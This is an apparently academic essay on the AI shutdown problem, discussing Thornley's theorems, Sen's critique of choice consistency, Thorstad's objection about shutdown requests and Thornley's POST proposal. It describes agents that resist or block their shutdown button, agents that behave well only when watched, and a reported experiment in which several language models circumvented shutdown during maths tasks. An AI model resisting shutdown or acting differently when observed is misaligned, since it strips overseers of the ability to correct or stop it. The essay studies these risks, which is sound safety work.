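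The definition covers only pairs, so by itself it implies nothing about choices from larger menus. Ten options form 45 pairs and 968 larger menus. Even if an agent's choices from pairs rank four options from best to worst, there are 324 ways it could choose from the five larger menus, and only one of them follows the ranking. So an agent could prefer, by this definition, leaving its shutdown button alone to either form of interference, and might still interfere when all three actions are available.

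Thornley therefore also assumes maximality, the principle that an agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one. The argument that agents will not resist shutdown depends on this assumption. Thornley first argues that, for each way of resisting, there is almost always some way of allowing shutdown that the agent would reliably choose if those were its only two options. Maximality then implies that the agent will not resist when other options are available as well. The definition of preference cannot justify this step from pairs to larger menus.

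### Why capable agents might be consistent

One reason to expect consistency is that inconsistent agents can waste resources. The best-known example is the money pump, which Bossert and Suzumura illustrate with a story from Howard Raiffa. Mr Jones prefers property A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, he pays a small premium to exchange it for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to get A back. He ends with the property he started with and less money. Each exchange involves only two properties, so the story gives a reason to avoid cycles in choices from pairs, but no reason to expect those choices to predict choices from larger menus.

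Thornley gives an argument from competence that does compare different menus. On Mondays, customers at an ice cream shop may choose a flavour or spin a wheel that chooses one for them. On Tuesdays they have to spin the wheel, but they can bribe the seller to make some flavours more likely. Spinning the wheel on Mondays and paying the bribe on Tuesdays would be strange, because a customer who cares about the flavour should choose it on Mondays, and one who doesn't care should save the money on Tuesdays.

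Training should discourage such behaviour too. Suppose an agent fetches coffee and picks at random between two identical cups. The user is happy with either, so training has nothing to correct. Now suppose a barista hands over one of the cups at random, and the agent bribes the barista to make the right-hand cup more likely. This wastes the user's money, so training would teach the agent not to pay. Thornley expects this to generalize, because if a trained agent chooses at random between two things, its user probably does not care which one it gets and would not want it to pay to change the odds.

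These arguments do not establish contraction consistency, though they are convincing about agents that give up resources for things they do not care about. The diner who orders steak tartare only when frog legs are on the menu violates the condition but wastes nothing. A more capable agent might infer more from a menu and so violate the condition more often.

Whether training favours menu-independent choices depends on what developers reward. If the reward for each option is the same whatever else is available, the best policy is to take the available option with the highest reward, which is choosing by a ranking. But if users mark an agent down for buying the most expensive item on offer, the best policy depends on the menu. Even a menu-independent reward does not guarantee consistent choices from menus unlike those in training.

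Whether an agent chooses consistently can depend on its training environment. Developers often train agents in Markov decision processes, environments in which the agent always knows what state it is in. These environments always have a best policy that involves no randomness, so training may produce an agent that reliably chooses the same option from each pair. To get random choices between trajectories of different lengths, Thornley's own proposal lowers the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and prevents the agent from observing or remembering the lengths it chose before.

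### Preferences as states that explain choices

Mentalists hold that preferences are states of an agent that help to explain its choices, while behaviourists hold that they are only patterns in those choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman is a prominent mentalist. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, summarizes his view as being that to prefer one option to another is to judge it better after considering everything relevant. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thought its defenders had turned a reasonable demand for testable theories into an unreasonable demand that theories never mention subjective states.

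In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) separate what counts as evidence from what a theory is about. Archaeologists study broken pots to learn how people lived, and economists can likewise study choices to learn about preferences. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them. Dietrich and List argue that economists should accept that preferences exist on the same grounds, since nearly every theory of individual choice includes something that plays the role of a preference.

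One objection to behaviourism is that it makes explanations circular. Beck argues that if a preference is just a pattern of choice, then saying someone ordered the vegetarian dish because they preferred it explains the choice by the choice itself. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that revealed preferences can explain choices by unifying them, without causing them. This reply depends on consistency, because a preference can unify choices only if it fits more than one of them.

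Another objection is that choices depend on beliefs. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's next choice badly. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that observers must describe options to fit the agent's beliefs, but argues that preferences between those options can still be patterns of choice. Thornley's approach already describes options this way, as lotteries whose probabilities come from the agent's own beliefs.

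Thoma argues for behaviourism on the grounds that it lets economists ignore the mechanism behind a choice. On this view, decision theory applies to any consistent chooser, and researchers have applied it successfully to rats and pigeons as well as people. Beck replies that mentalism can be just as general if a state counts as a preference because of its causal role, since different mechanisms could then play the same role in a person, a pigeon or a machine.

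### What the mentalist reply changes for prediction

If an agent's choices from every menu are known and fit a ranking, that ranking is unique. Dietrich and List grant that it is then mainly a metaphysical question whether the preferences are anything more than the choices. A mentalist and a behaviourist would make the same predictions about those menus. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone whose choices consistently minimize their own happiness. A ranking inferred from those choices would be a terrible guide to their welfare but would predict the choices perfectly.

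The dispute matters more when circumstances change. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, someone receives the files of two job candidates in alphabetical order and picks the one on top. If this person did the same with larger piles, the choices would satisfy every consistency condition and fit an alphabetical ranking of the candidates. The ranking would predict choices from every alphabetical pile but fail once someone shuffled the files. Consistency across menus supports predictions about other menus in similar circumstances. To know which changes of circumstance matter, an observer needs some idea of why the agent chooses as it does.

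Explanations matter even more when choices violate contraction consistency. Dietrich and List discuss a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when there are three sizes, but takes the small one when the large apple is gone. The guest might be following a rule of politeness or trying to impress the host. Both explanations fit these choices, but they imply different choices when nobody is watching. Dietrich and List therefore recommend looking at further evidence, such as how people choose in new situations and what they say about their reasons.

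The same problem arises for an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone in every test. It may have a stable preference for doing so, or it may have learned that its operators watch the tests. Thornley's definition does not require developers to know which explanation is true, but they need some evidence about which is true to predict what the agent will do when unobserved. Looking inside the agent might provide that evidence, although Thornley doubts that developers can yet check whether an agent has learned what they meant to teach it.

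## Sen's case that choices alone cannot be inconsistent

The economist Amartya Sen argued that whether choices are inconsistent depends on the reasons for them, which can differ between two people who make the same choices. In 1993, he called the idea of purely internal consistency of choice "essentially confused". If he is right, a violation of contraction consistency or the weak axiom does not by itself show that anything is wrong with an agent.

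### Why choices cannot contradict each other

Two statements are inconsistent if they cannot both be true. "The shop is open" and "the shop is not open" contradict each other whatever the speaker's reasons for saying them. Choices are actions, so they are neither true nor false. Someone who takes x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z} has therefore not contradicted themselves in this sense.

An observer must turn the choices into statements before finding a contradiction here. If the first choice means "x is better than y" and the second means "y is better than x", the two statements cannot both be true. But reading the choices this way requires assumptions about the person's aims: that the person is trying to take the best option, and that whether x is better than y does not depend on whether z is available. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring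 to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms.

Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, applies the argument to the weak axiom, expansion consistency and several conditions on choice under uncertainty, as well as to contraction consistency. He accepts that there are still pragmatic reasons to use such conditions, but thinks any attempt to defend or even interpret them without an external reference will fail. His 1993 paper also proves a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem that places no internal consistency condition on society's choices.

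Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, separates two claims in Sen's argument. The first is that for every formal condition on choice, there are cases in which a reasonable person violates it. The second is that a condition is binding only given assumptions about what the person prefers. Sen uses the same examples to support both claims.

### Guests with good manners

A guest at a party is offered a tray with several pears and one apple. The guest would like the apple but takes a pear, because it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. These choices violate contraction consistency, because the guest would choose an apple from the fuller tray but not once the other apple is gone.

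In another version, the guest can also take nothing. The guest takes nothing if there is only one apple, whichever apple it is, and takes an apple if there are two. This also violates expansion consistency, because the guest chooses to take nothing when offered either one-apple menu but not when offered the two menus combined.

A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, never taking the largest, follows one simple rule but repeatedly violates contraction consistency. Suppose there are ten slices of different sizes and the guest chooses the second largest. If someone else removes the largest slice, the guest's choice is now the largest one left, so the guest switches to the next one down. The same thing happens each time the largest remaining slice is removed, until only two are left.

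An observer who sees only the choices could easily miss this rule. Suppose someone always picks the second-best option by some ordering. Kalai and colleagues found that the number of separate rankings needed to explain all of that person's choices is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, rounded up. That is 4 rankings for 16 slices and 10 for 1,000. They point out that these rankings look nothing like the explanation anyone would give after hearing about the guest's manners. They agree with Sen that economists should correct a description of the options that leaves out someone's motives, whether or not the choices violate contraction consistency.

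Norms of fairness can have the same effect. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), an arbitrator settles a dispute between two people and wants each to get less than the best they could have hoped for. Suppose the outcomes that one person would prefer to this settlement then become impossible. That person would now give up nothing, while the other would still fall well short of their best outcome. The arbitrator therefore chooses a different settlement, although the original one is still available. This violates contraction consistency, which John Nash required in his theory of bargaining.

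Other examples concern the freedom to refuse. In one that Baccelli takes from Sen's later work, a reader in an authoritarian country buys the official newspaper when a dissident paper is also on sale. Once the government bans the dissident paper, the reader buys nothing, to avoid letting the government make the choice. This also violates contraction consistency, since the reader could still buy the official paper. Baccelli replies that such people's real concern is which menu they face. The reader would choose the menu with both papers over the menu with one, and these choices between menus violate no consistency condition.

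### Menus that reveal something

The diner who switches to steak when frog's legs are on the menu also comes from Luce and Raiffa's book. The diner first avoids steak because a mediocre restaurant would ruin it, then orders it after taking the frog's legs as a sign that the restaurant is good. Kalai and colleagues observe that two rankings are enough to explain these choices, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

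Sen's own example of an informative menu is an invitation. A man asks a woman he met a few hours ago whether she would like to have coffee with him, and she accepts rather than go home. When he adds that they could smoke marijuana together instead, she goes home. She chooses to go home from the three options but not from the original two, so this also violates contraction consistency. She has no interest in the extra option, but she has learned something about the man from his offering it.

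*Choice, Internal Consistency and Rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2011) distinguishes these cases from the ones about manners. The customer wants a good steak and the woman wants to avoid people who use drugs. Both could state their aims without mentioning a menu, which matters to them only as evidence. The polite guest's rule is about the menu itself, because whether a fruit is the last of its kind depends on what else is on the tray.

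Baccelli objects that the woman's choices in the invitation example violate contraction consistency only if the menus come in a certain order. If the man had mentioned marijuana first and then withdrawn that offer, she would have gone home both times, because she would still know what she had learned about him. A choice function assigns choices to a set of menus, not to a sequence of them. Baccelli therefore thinks we should ask what people would choose after learning everything they can from the menus, which removes the violation.

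Baccelli acknowledges that this reply depends on treating the menus as several views of one real situation, in which the man either uses drugs or does not. If someone instead treats each menu as a separate hypothetical situation, the woman cannot carry information from one menu to the next, and the violation remains. Tests of AI agents can resemble either case, depending on whether the agent remembers earlier menus or developers erase its memory between tests.

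### What the examples establish

A common reply to Sen is to describe the options in more detail, so that taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two apples. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that this can remove the violations, but they think this supports Sen, because nobody can pick the right description without knowing what the guest cares about.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of irrationality. Someone might have irrational goals, such as wanting to torture as many animals as possible, or might make choices that do not fit their goals, whatever those are. Economists have mostly avoided judging goals and used consistency conditions to detect the second kind. Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that this cannot work without information about goals, because choices that fit one set of goals may not fit another. Starting from preferences instead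 of choices does not help, since an observer must still decide what the preferences are about.

The same problem arises when consistency conditions are tested as scientific hypotheses. Every test of contraction consistency also tests the assumption that the experimenter has described the options as the agent sees them. If the choices violate the condition, either the hypothesis or the description could be wrong. A person or machine might care about many things, so an experimenter can never completely rule out that the description leaves out a goal. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think an observer can conclude at most that the agent's choices are incoherent if the description includes everything the agent cares about. They think it is equally wrong to assume that a hidden goal always explains the violation.

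Baccelli supports Sen's claim about preferences by imagining a twin for each person in the examples. The polite guest's twin makes the same choices and starts with the same beliefs, but doesn't care about manners and just wants the nicest fruit. It makes no sense for the twin to take a pear when there is one apple and an apple when there are two. Their choices and initial beliefs are the same, so only the difference in preferences can explain why the guest is coherent and the twin is not.

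But Baccelli doubts Sen's claim that every condition has exceptions. In each example, the person's choices satisfy contraction consistency once an observer describes those choices as the person does. The cake-lover who always takes the second-largest slice chooses consistently among ranks of size. Baccelli suggests that coherent people may always satisfy the condition with respect to something, although an observer may not know in advance what.

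A variation on this example suggests that Sen could have gone further. Suppose the guest thinks it is fine to take the last apple if the host has already had one. The guest might then sensibly choose differently from the same menu on two occasions, so no choice function would describe the guest's choices.

### A standard without α or β

The philosopher Arif Ahmed also thinks that the usual conditions demand too much. In *What rationality is* (2020), he argues that rationality places some constraints on what people choose, but that neither α nor β is among them. He looks for a standard that someone could fail, and that gives irrational people a reason to change that they would themselves accept.

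The standard compares choosing directly from all the possible outcomes with reaching one through a series of smaller decisions. For Ahmed, people are irrational if some series of decisions could lead them, through their own choices, to an outcome that they would have rejected at the start. Suppose one restaurant serves egg, ham and tuna sandwiches, and another serves ham sandwiches, tuna sandwiches and salad. Someone who would take only the salad out of all four dishes, but who goes to the first restaurant, ends up worse off by their own standards than if someone had handed them the salad.

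Some violations of α pass this test. Suppose someone takes x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}, but would accept either x or y when offered all three options. This violates α, because they may choose y from the full menu but not from {x, y}. Any division of the three options into smaller menus puts y in one of them, and this person takes x or y from every menu that contains y, so they can always reach an acceptable outcome. The traveller who violates β in choosing between Amsterdam, Brussels and Korea also passes.

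Ahmed still requires expansion consistency (γ), because someone who violates it could end up with an option they would have rejected from the full menu. Such a person might take x from menu S and might take x from menu T, but would never take x from the two combined. If they first have to choose between S and T, they could end up with x either way.

The polite guest fails Ahmed's test. Suppose there are three slices of cake, and the guest must either take the large one now or move on to a choice between the small and the medium one. From all three, the guest would take the medium slice. But once the large slice is gone, the medium one is the largest left, so the guest takes the small one. The guest therefore ends up with either the large or the small slice, though they would have chosen neither from all three. A similar sequence creates the same problem for anyone who always picks exactly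 one option and violates contraction consistency. The violations that Ahmed permits occur only when several options are choosable from the larger menu.

But the guest can reply that taking the medium slice was polite only while there was a larger one on the plate, so they never wanted it unconditionally. Ahmed's test relies on the assumption that people want the series of decisions to give them whatever they would choose from the full menu. This is an assumption about aims, so Sen's argument still applies to the test.

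Sen's argument and Ahmed's both concern what rationality requires. Thornley's theorems assume only that an agent has menu-independent preferences, not that rationality requires them. Sen's examples therefore do not refute the theorems, but they undermine one reason for expecting the theorems to apply, namely that sensible agents must be consistent.

### Asking an agent to shut down

Thorstad cites Sen's 1993 paper as a challenge to menu-independence but does not pursue that challenge. Thorstad's own objection to the First Theorem is that people would normally ask a dangerous agent to shut down before switching it off, and the theorem leaves this step out.

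Thorstad compares this with walking a dog that picks up something disgusting. The dog unconditionally prefers to eat it, but drops it when told to, because its preference conditional on the command is to drop it. In Thorstad's view, the First Theorem describes only what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to do anything.

Thorstad therefore adds a step to the model, in which a person may request a shutdown before the agent decides what to do about the button. The request could change the agent's behaviour by changing its beliefs. People rarely interrupt a useful system for no reason, so a request is evidence that continuing could go badly wrong. Suppose the agent values continuing safely at 10, shutting down at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it believes the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, continuing has an expected value of about 9, so it prefers to continue. If the request raises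 that chance to 2%, the expected value falls to about −10, and it prefers to shut down. The preference reverses at a probability of just under 1%.

The request also changes what the agent is choosing between, because preventing a press now means defying someone. An agent that cares about respecting human preferences may not mind whether it interfered with the button when nobody had made a request, but it will mind once somebody has. It then violates Thornley's condition that agents are indifferent to attempts to manipulate the button. The change in beliefs does not require giving up this condition, since the agent may not resist just because it expects better results from shutting down.

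### How a request differs from an informative menu

A request changes the agent's beliefs much as seeing frog's legs on the menu changes the customer's. Both learn something about an option they already had and change their minds. The request also changes what the agent is choosing between, and this effect is closer to the example of the polite guest, where a norm makes an otherwise acceptable action wrong.

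But a request does not change the agent's options. With or without it, the agent can prevent a press, leave the button alone or cause a press. Menu-independence restricts how preferences may change from one menu to another, so an agent that changes its preferences because of a request does not violate it. The man in Sen's example could have mentioned that he smokes marijuana without offering any. The woman would have learned the same thing and gone home, but the menu would not have changed, so her choices would not have violated contraction consistency. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give the simpler case of someone who eats cold salad in hot weather and hot soup in cold weather.

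Thornley's framework can handle the change in beliefs, because the lotteries in the theorem already use the agent's own probabilities, and a request changes those probabilities. If the agent then prefers what it expects after a press to what it expects without one, the First Theorem implies that it will try to cause a press. Thornley counts this as a failure, because a well-behaved agent should not interfere with the button, either to cause a press or to prevent one. Thorstad drops that requirement, on the grounds that it may not be bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

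An option could also carry information about shutdown, which would match Sen's examples more closely. Suppose an agent can use a control panel to block the shutdown button. Some panels also have a switch that triggers a shutdown, and the agent has learned that operators watch those panels closely. It might then leave the button alone when the switch is present but block it when the switch is missing. This violates contraction consistency, and testing the agent only on panels with the switch would make it look safer than it is.

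### Agents that do not care what people want

One reply to Thorstad is that a request works this way only if the agent cares about the people who make it or about the harm they are trying to avoid. Consider an agent that cares only about discovering facts. If it learns that its operators fear a disaster, but still expects to discover just as many facts, it has no new reason to shut down. It also learns from the request that the shutdown button is more likely to be pressed. Suppose the agent can reduce the chance of a press to 10%, and the request raises the chance without resistance from 50% to 90%. Resisting now lowers the chance by 80 percentage points instead of 40, so the agent has twice as much to gain from it.

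Thorstad accepts that agents with little concern for people would be a problem, but argues that anyone who expects such agents must defend that assumption. Thornley argues that it would be hard to create an agent that always does what we want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of this and still avoid causing a catastrophe when emphatically warned, just as a disobedient dog does not eat its owner. A similar reply applies to Thornley's doubts about training agents to dislike manipulating the button, since developers would need to train that dislike only if agents were otherwise inclined to ignore such warnings.

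Thorstad's conclusion is also limited to shutdowns that would prevent an existential catastrophe, where a request should be strong evidence of danger. Operators also switch systems off to save money or install a newer version. Those requests give little evidence of the risks of continuing, so to comply, an agent would need to respect the operators' wishes for their own sake.

An experiment that Thorstad discusses provides some evidence on how much requests matter for language models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown and kept solving problems between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers also told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5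 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%.

A team at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the models were told why they were being shut down, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them. This fits Thorstad's view that clear requests with clear reasons can change what an agent does. But complying meant only leaving a few maths problems unfinished, and the models may have complied because they follow instructions, not because they care what people want. The experiments therefore don't show what an agent would do if a request conflicted with something it valued much more.

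## Saving consistency by describing options more finely

One reply to Sen is that the polite guest never faced the same option twice, because taking the last apple is not the same as taking one of two. On this view, the guest's choices seem inconsistent only because both options are described as "taking an apple".

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, apply this reply to a guest who takes the small slice of cake when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when offered a large one as well. One new description adds what the guest leaves for others, as in "the small slice for me and the medium one for my friend". Another, which they credit to Neumann, describes the slices by rank, so the menus become {second-largest, largest} and {smallest, second-largest, largest}.

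Baccelli and Mongin write that neither new description allows a comparison between the menus, so contraction consistency no longer applies. This is true of the first description, but when slices are described by rank, the larger menu still contains the smaller one, so the condition still applies. The polite guest, who violates it when slices are described by size, now satisfies it by taking the second-largest slice from both menus. Someone who always takes the medium slice now violates it, because that slice is second-largest of three but largest of two.

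### Why unlimited redescription empties the conditions

Suppose an observer labels every option with the menu it came from, so option x on menu S becomes (x, S). Different menus then have no labelled options in common.

Every choice function then satisfies all four consistency conditions, because no labelled option is on more than one menu. Contraction consistency and property β compare a menu with a larger one that contains it, but no labelled menu contains another. Expansion consistency applies only to an option choosable from two menus, and the weak axiom applies only to two menus that share at least two options.

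Every choice function fits a ranking of options labelled by menu, where (x, S) is option x on menu S. The ranking puts (x, S) in the top tier if the agent might choose x from S and in the bottom tier if not, and it treats all labelled options within a tier as tied. It is complete and transitive. The agent can always choose something from S, so the best labelled options on each menu are exactly the ones it might choose. But the observer has to see the choice from a menu before placing its options, so they can't use the ranking to predict choices from new menus.

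Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024) shows how the same method removes a cycle. Herb, an investor, wants only a high return, but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different options, Herb can rank the first above Renault, Renault above Volkswagen, and Volkswagen above the second. Howard Raiffa complained that under a similar treatment of gambles, which distinguishes winning nothing with regret from winning nothing without it, "no longer is zero the same as zero" (quoted by Baccelli and Mongin).

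### Broome's rule

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed limiting redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. If cowardice is a good reason to prefer one outcome to another, staying at home to avoid the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home to avoid Rome, and Maurice's preferences contain no cycle. Herb's preferences, by contrast, are still cyclical if Fiat shares bring the same return whichever alternative he turns down, because the shares are then a single outcome.

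Broome also considered keeping the finer descriptions and requiring people to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in a relevant way. Filipović notes that Broome regarded the two proposals as essentially the same condition.

Both proposals require a judgement about which preferences are rational. This is a problem for what *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) calls moderate Humeanism, the view that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. Mamou's *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018) reconstructs Broome's argument that transitivity rules out nothing unless redescription is limited, and that his limit makes some single preferences irrational, such as Herb's preference between the two kinds of Fiat shares.

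Mamou replies that decision theory already assumes a description that contains everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory should settle which descriptions are legitimate. Filipović objects that this again allows Herb's preferences, since the alternative to Fiat clearly matters to Herb.

Broome's rule can also be hard to apply. Filipović imagines that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home and feel silly after refusing to visit them. To decide whether this feeling makes staying at home a different outcome, we need to know whether it makes staying at home worse. But that depends on whether Maurice is right to care about the feeling, which is what we were using the rule to decide.

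The philosopher James Dreier also objected, and Baccelli and Mongin agree, that a good reason might fit someone's choices without being that person's reason. For example, a twin of the polite guest might make the same choices but care only about getting the nicest fruit. Broome's rule treats the last apple as a different option from other apples because politeness could justify a preference between them, so it counts the twin as consistent. Baccelli and Mongin would rather rely on the agent's actual preferences, and use Broome's rule only when finding those out is impractical or unnecessary.

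Dreier's own test uses hypothetical choices that nobody could offer. For example, Maurice's preferences are intransitive after all if he would not prefer staying at home to mountaineering even when staying at home was not cowardly. Filipović replies that Herb could easily pass this test by preferring "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen. The test is also difficult to apply to an agent whose preferences we know only from its choices, because no menu contains both of the two options it compares.

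### Keeping the options fixed and adding a norm

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, keep the original descriptions of the options and state the agent's norm separately. A norm is a list of pairs (S, w), each of which forbids choosing option w from menu S. The norm must permit at least one option on every menu. An agent's choices fit a ranking given the norm if, for every menu S, C(S) consists of the permitted options that rank at least as high as every other permitted option.

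Suppose a guest can take an apple or nothing, and a norm forbids taking an apple when it is the only one. The guest takes nothing when there is one apple, but takes the red apple when there is a red one and a green one. These choices fit a ranking with red first, green second and nothing last. When there is only one apple, the guest takes nothing, even though the apple ranks higher, because that is the only permitted option.

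An option x is revealed at least as good as y if x is choosable from some menu on which y is permitted. Bossert and Suzumura also prove that the choices fit a complete and transitive ranking, given the norm, exactly when every menu meets this condition: a permitted option is choosable if chains of these comparisons connect it to every permitted option on the menu. If the norm forbids nothing, this is the standard theory.

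Broome's rule explains the same guest's choices differently. If rudeness is a good reason to leave the last apple, there are five outcomes: taking nothing, taking a red last apple, taking a green last apple, taking the red apple and leaving the green, and taking the green apple and leaving the red. The guest ranks taking one apple and leaving another above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple.

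Adding a menu on which the guest must take one of the two apples lets us compare how much the two methods exclude. This gives four menus and 24 ways of picking exactly one option from each. The table is based on the assumptions that taking nothing is the same outcome on every menu and that being able to refuse does not change what it means to take one of two apples.

| Description | Patterns allowed, out of 24 | Allows the polite guest? |
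|---|---|---|
| Three options and no norm | 6 | No |
| Three options and the norm | 4 | Yes |
| Five outcomes under Broome's rule | 16 | Yes |
| Every option labelled with its menu | 24 | Yes |

Broome's rule allows more patterns of choice because it only classes the last apple as a different outcome, so the guest may still prefer taking it to taking nothing. Bossert and Suzumura, by contrast, assume that the guest follows the norm. Both methods exclude a guest who takes the red apple when refusing is possible but the green one when it is not.

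Baccelli and Mongin object that the norm saves contraction consistency only because the condition no longer applies to the polite guest when there is a single apple, since the norm forbids taking it. They would prefer a principle that required the guest's choices to one that merely allowed them.

Norms, like labels, can be made to fit any choices. Given any choice function, an observer could invent a norm that forbids every option the agent does not choose, and then rank all the options as tied. Bossert and Suzumura place no restrictions on where norms come from, although they do not suggest that every norm is desirable. To make a prediction, an observer has to state the norm before seeing the choices, or find other evidence for it.

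When a menu reveals information, Bossert and Suzumura redescribe the options rather than use norms. In their version of Sen's invitation, someone accepts an offer of tea but stays at home when the host also offers cocaine. When the host offers only tea, accepting could mean having it in a home where people use cocaine or in one where they do not. The offer of cocaine rules out the second, better possibility. The options are therefore better described as sets of possible outcomes, and "tea" is a different set on each menu.

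Thornley's lotteries already work this way, since they use the agent's own probabilities. The agent that blocks its shutdown button only when the control panel lacks the closely watched switch expects blocking to have different results when the switch is there. Blocking therefore gives a different lottery on each panel, so the agent's preferences between lotteries may be menu-independent even though its actions violate contraction consistency.

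### Whether a trajectory can appear on two menus

Even without a difference in beliefs, Thornley's definitions describe options very finely. Each lottery is over whole trajectories, including past states and actions. If the state determines which actions are available, as is common in such models, a trajectory also records every menu the agent has faced.

Suppose an agent can prevent a button press, leave the button alone or cause a press at one control panel, but can take only the first two actions at another. It leaves the button alone at the first panel and prevents a press at the second. This violates contraction consistency if the options are actions. But if the options are trajectories, leaving the button alone at the first panel is a different option from leaving it alone at the second, because the two trajectories pass through different states. The two menus then have no options in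 common, so the agent's choices don't violate contraction consistency.

The same holds more generally. If two menus belong to separate possible histories, no trajectory appears on both. Otherwise, one menu comes later in the same history as the other, and a trajectory can appear on both. For example, an agent might choose a door that it knows leads to a kitchen, where it will make coffee. That trajectory is an option when the agent chooses a door and again when it is in the kitchen. The two menus can't share any other option, because the agent's other options at the first choice all involve going through a different door.

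So no two lotteries appear together on more than one menu, and an agent's choices in this model cannot show that its preference between two lotteries depends on the menu. Menu-independence still restricts the agent's preferences, because Thornley states it for every set of lotteries, including sets the agent could never face. A trajectory could also recur if the state left out some facts about which actions were available.

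To learn about one panel from choices at another, a developer needs some reason to treat different trajectories as equivalent. Thornley's theorems include three indifference conditions, and only one provides this:

- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation does not connect trajectories from the two panels, because it ignores only differences in the agent's actions, and these trajectories also differ in their states.
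- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries extends existing indifference from trajectories to lotteries. It does not make the agent indifferent between any two trajectories to begin with.
- Pareto Indifference, which Thornley assumes only for the Third Theorem, makes the agent indifferent between trajectories if it achieves its goals equally well at each step and people press the button at the same time, if ever. This can connect trajectories from different menus.

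Suppose the agent cares only about discovering facts and is certain what each action will lead to. Leaving the button alone leads to the same discoveries and shutdown time at both panels. The same is true of preventing a press. By Pareto Indifference, the agent is therefore indifferent between the two panels' versions of each option. If it prefers leaving the button alone to preventing a press at the first panel, by Transitivity it must also do so at the second. An agent whose preference switches between the panels must therefore violate Pareto Indifference, Transitivity or menu-independence. If the outcomes are uncertain, the argument also needs the condition on indifference-shifted lotteries.

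Pareto Indifference plays the same role here as Broome's requirement of indifference, though Thornley assumes that an agent satisfies it and does not claim that rationality requires it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a reply to Baccelli and Mongin, similarly suggests keeping the expected utility rule simple and constraining the utility function. In either case, someone must decide what the agent's utility depends on. If the agent also aims to behave well at panels that people watch, two trajectories with the same discoveries may differ in utility, and Pareto Indifference no longer applies to them.

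### Whether a full description makes every agent a utility maximizer

The same issue arose in an online discussion of Thornley's proposal to give agents incomplete preferences. In standard utility theory, an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility if its preferences between lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy two further axioms. A critic argued that Thornley's agents only seem to fall outside this theory, because Thornley's outcomes leave out part of what the agents care about. These agents avoid options worse than something they turned down earlier. The critic argued that if the outcomes include what an agent turned down, its preferences satisfy the axioms.

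Thornley accepted that anyone can make an agent satisfy the axioms trivially by redescribing what its preferences are about, but did not see this as a problem for the proposal. Developers need to know whether an agent will give something up to change when it shuts down, and they cannot learn that from calling it a utility maximizer.

Thornley's example was an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If its preferences are about flavours, it is wasting money, and we might expect a more capable agent to stop, but if they are about sequences of trades, it may be getting what it wants. We therefore can't predict anything from the argument that capable agents will become utility maximizers until we specify what their preferences are about.

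The critic included history in the outcomes because they wanted to train AI systems to care about maintaining a certain relationship with the people they work for, and not about whether anyone presses a button. Thornley worried that such complex preferences might be harder to train reliably.

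## Incomplete preferences that stay consistent when options are removed

Thornley's solution to the shutdown problem is to train agents to satisfy some consistency conditions and not others. Thornley asks which simple conditions would together make an agent safe and useful, whereas philosophers usually ask which conditions a rational agent must satisfy. Thornley calls this approach constructive decision theory.

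The proposal is a backup in case developers cannot train agents that always do what people want, or that reliably dislike resisting shutdown. Both aims depend on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent is resisting shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids it by satisfying its user. Thornley expects it to be easier to train agents to satisfy simpler conditions.

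### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The main condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end in shutdown at the same time, but has no preference between any two that end at different times. It chooses at random when offered two trajectories of different lengths.

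Suppose the agent that discovers facts satisfied POST. It would reliably choose a long trajectory with 5 facts over a long one with 2. But it would choose at random between a short trajectory with 1 fact and a long one with 5, and would still do so if the long one had 5,000. Its preferences are incomplete, so the Second Theorem does not apply to it.

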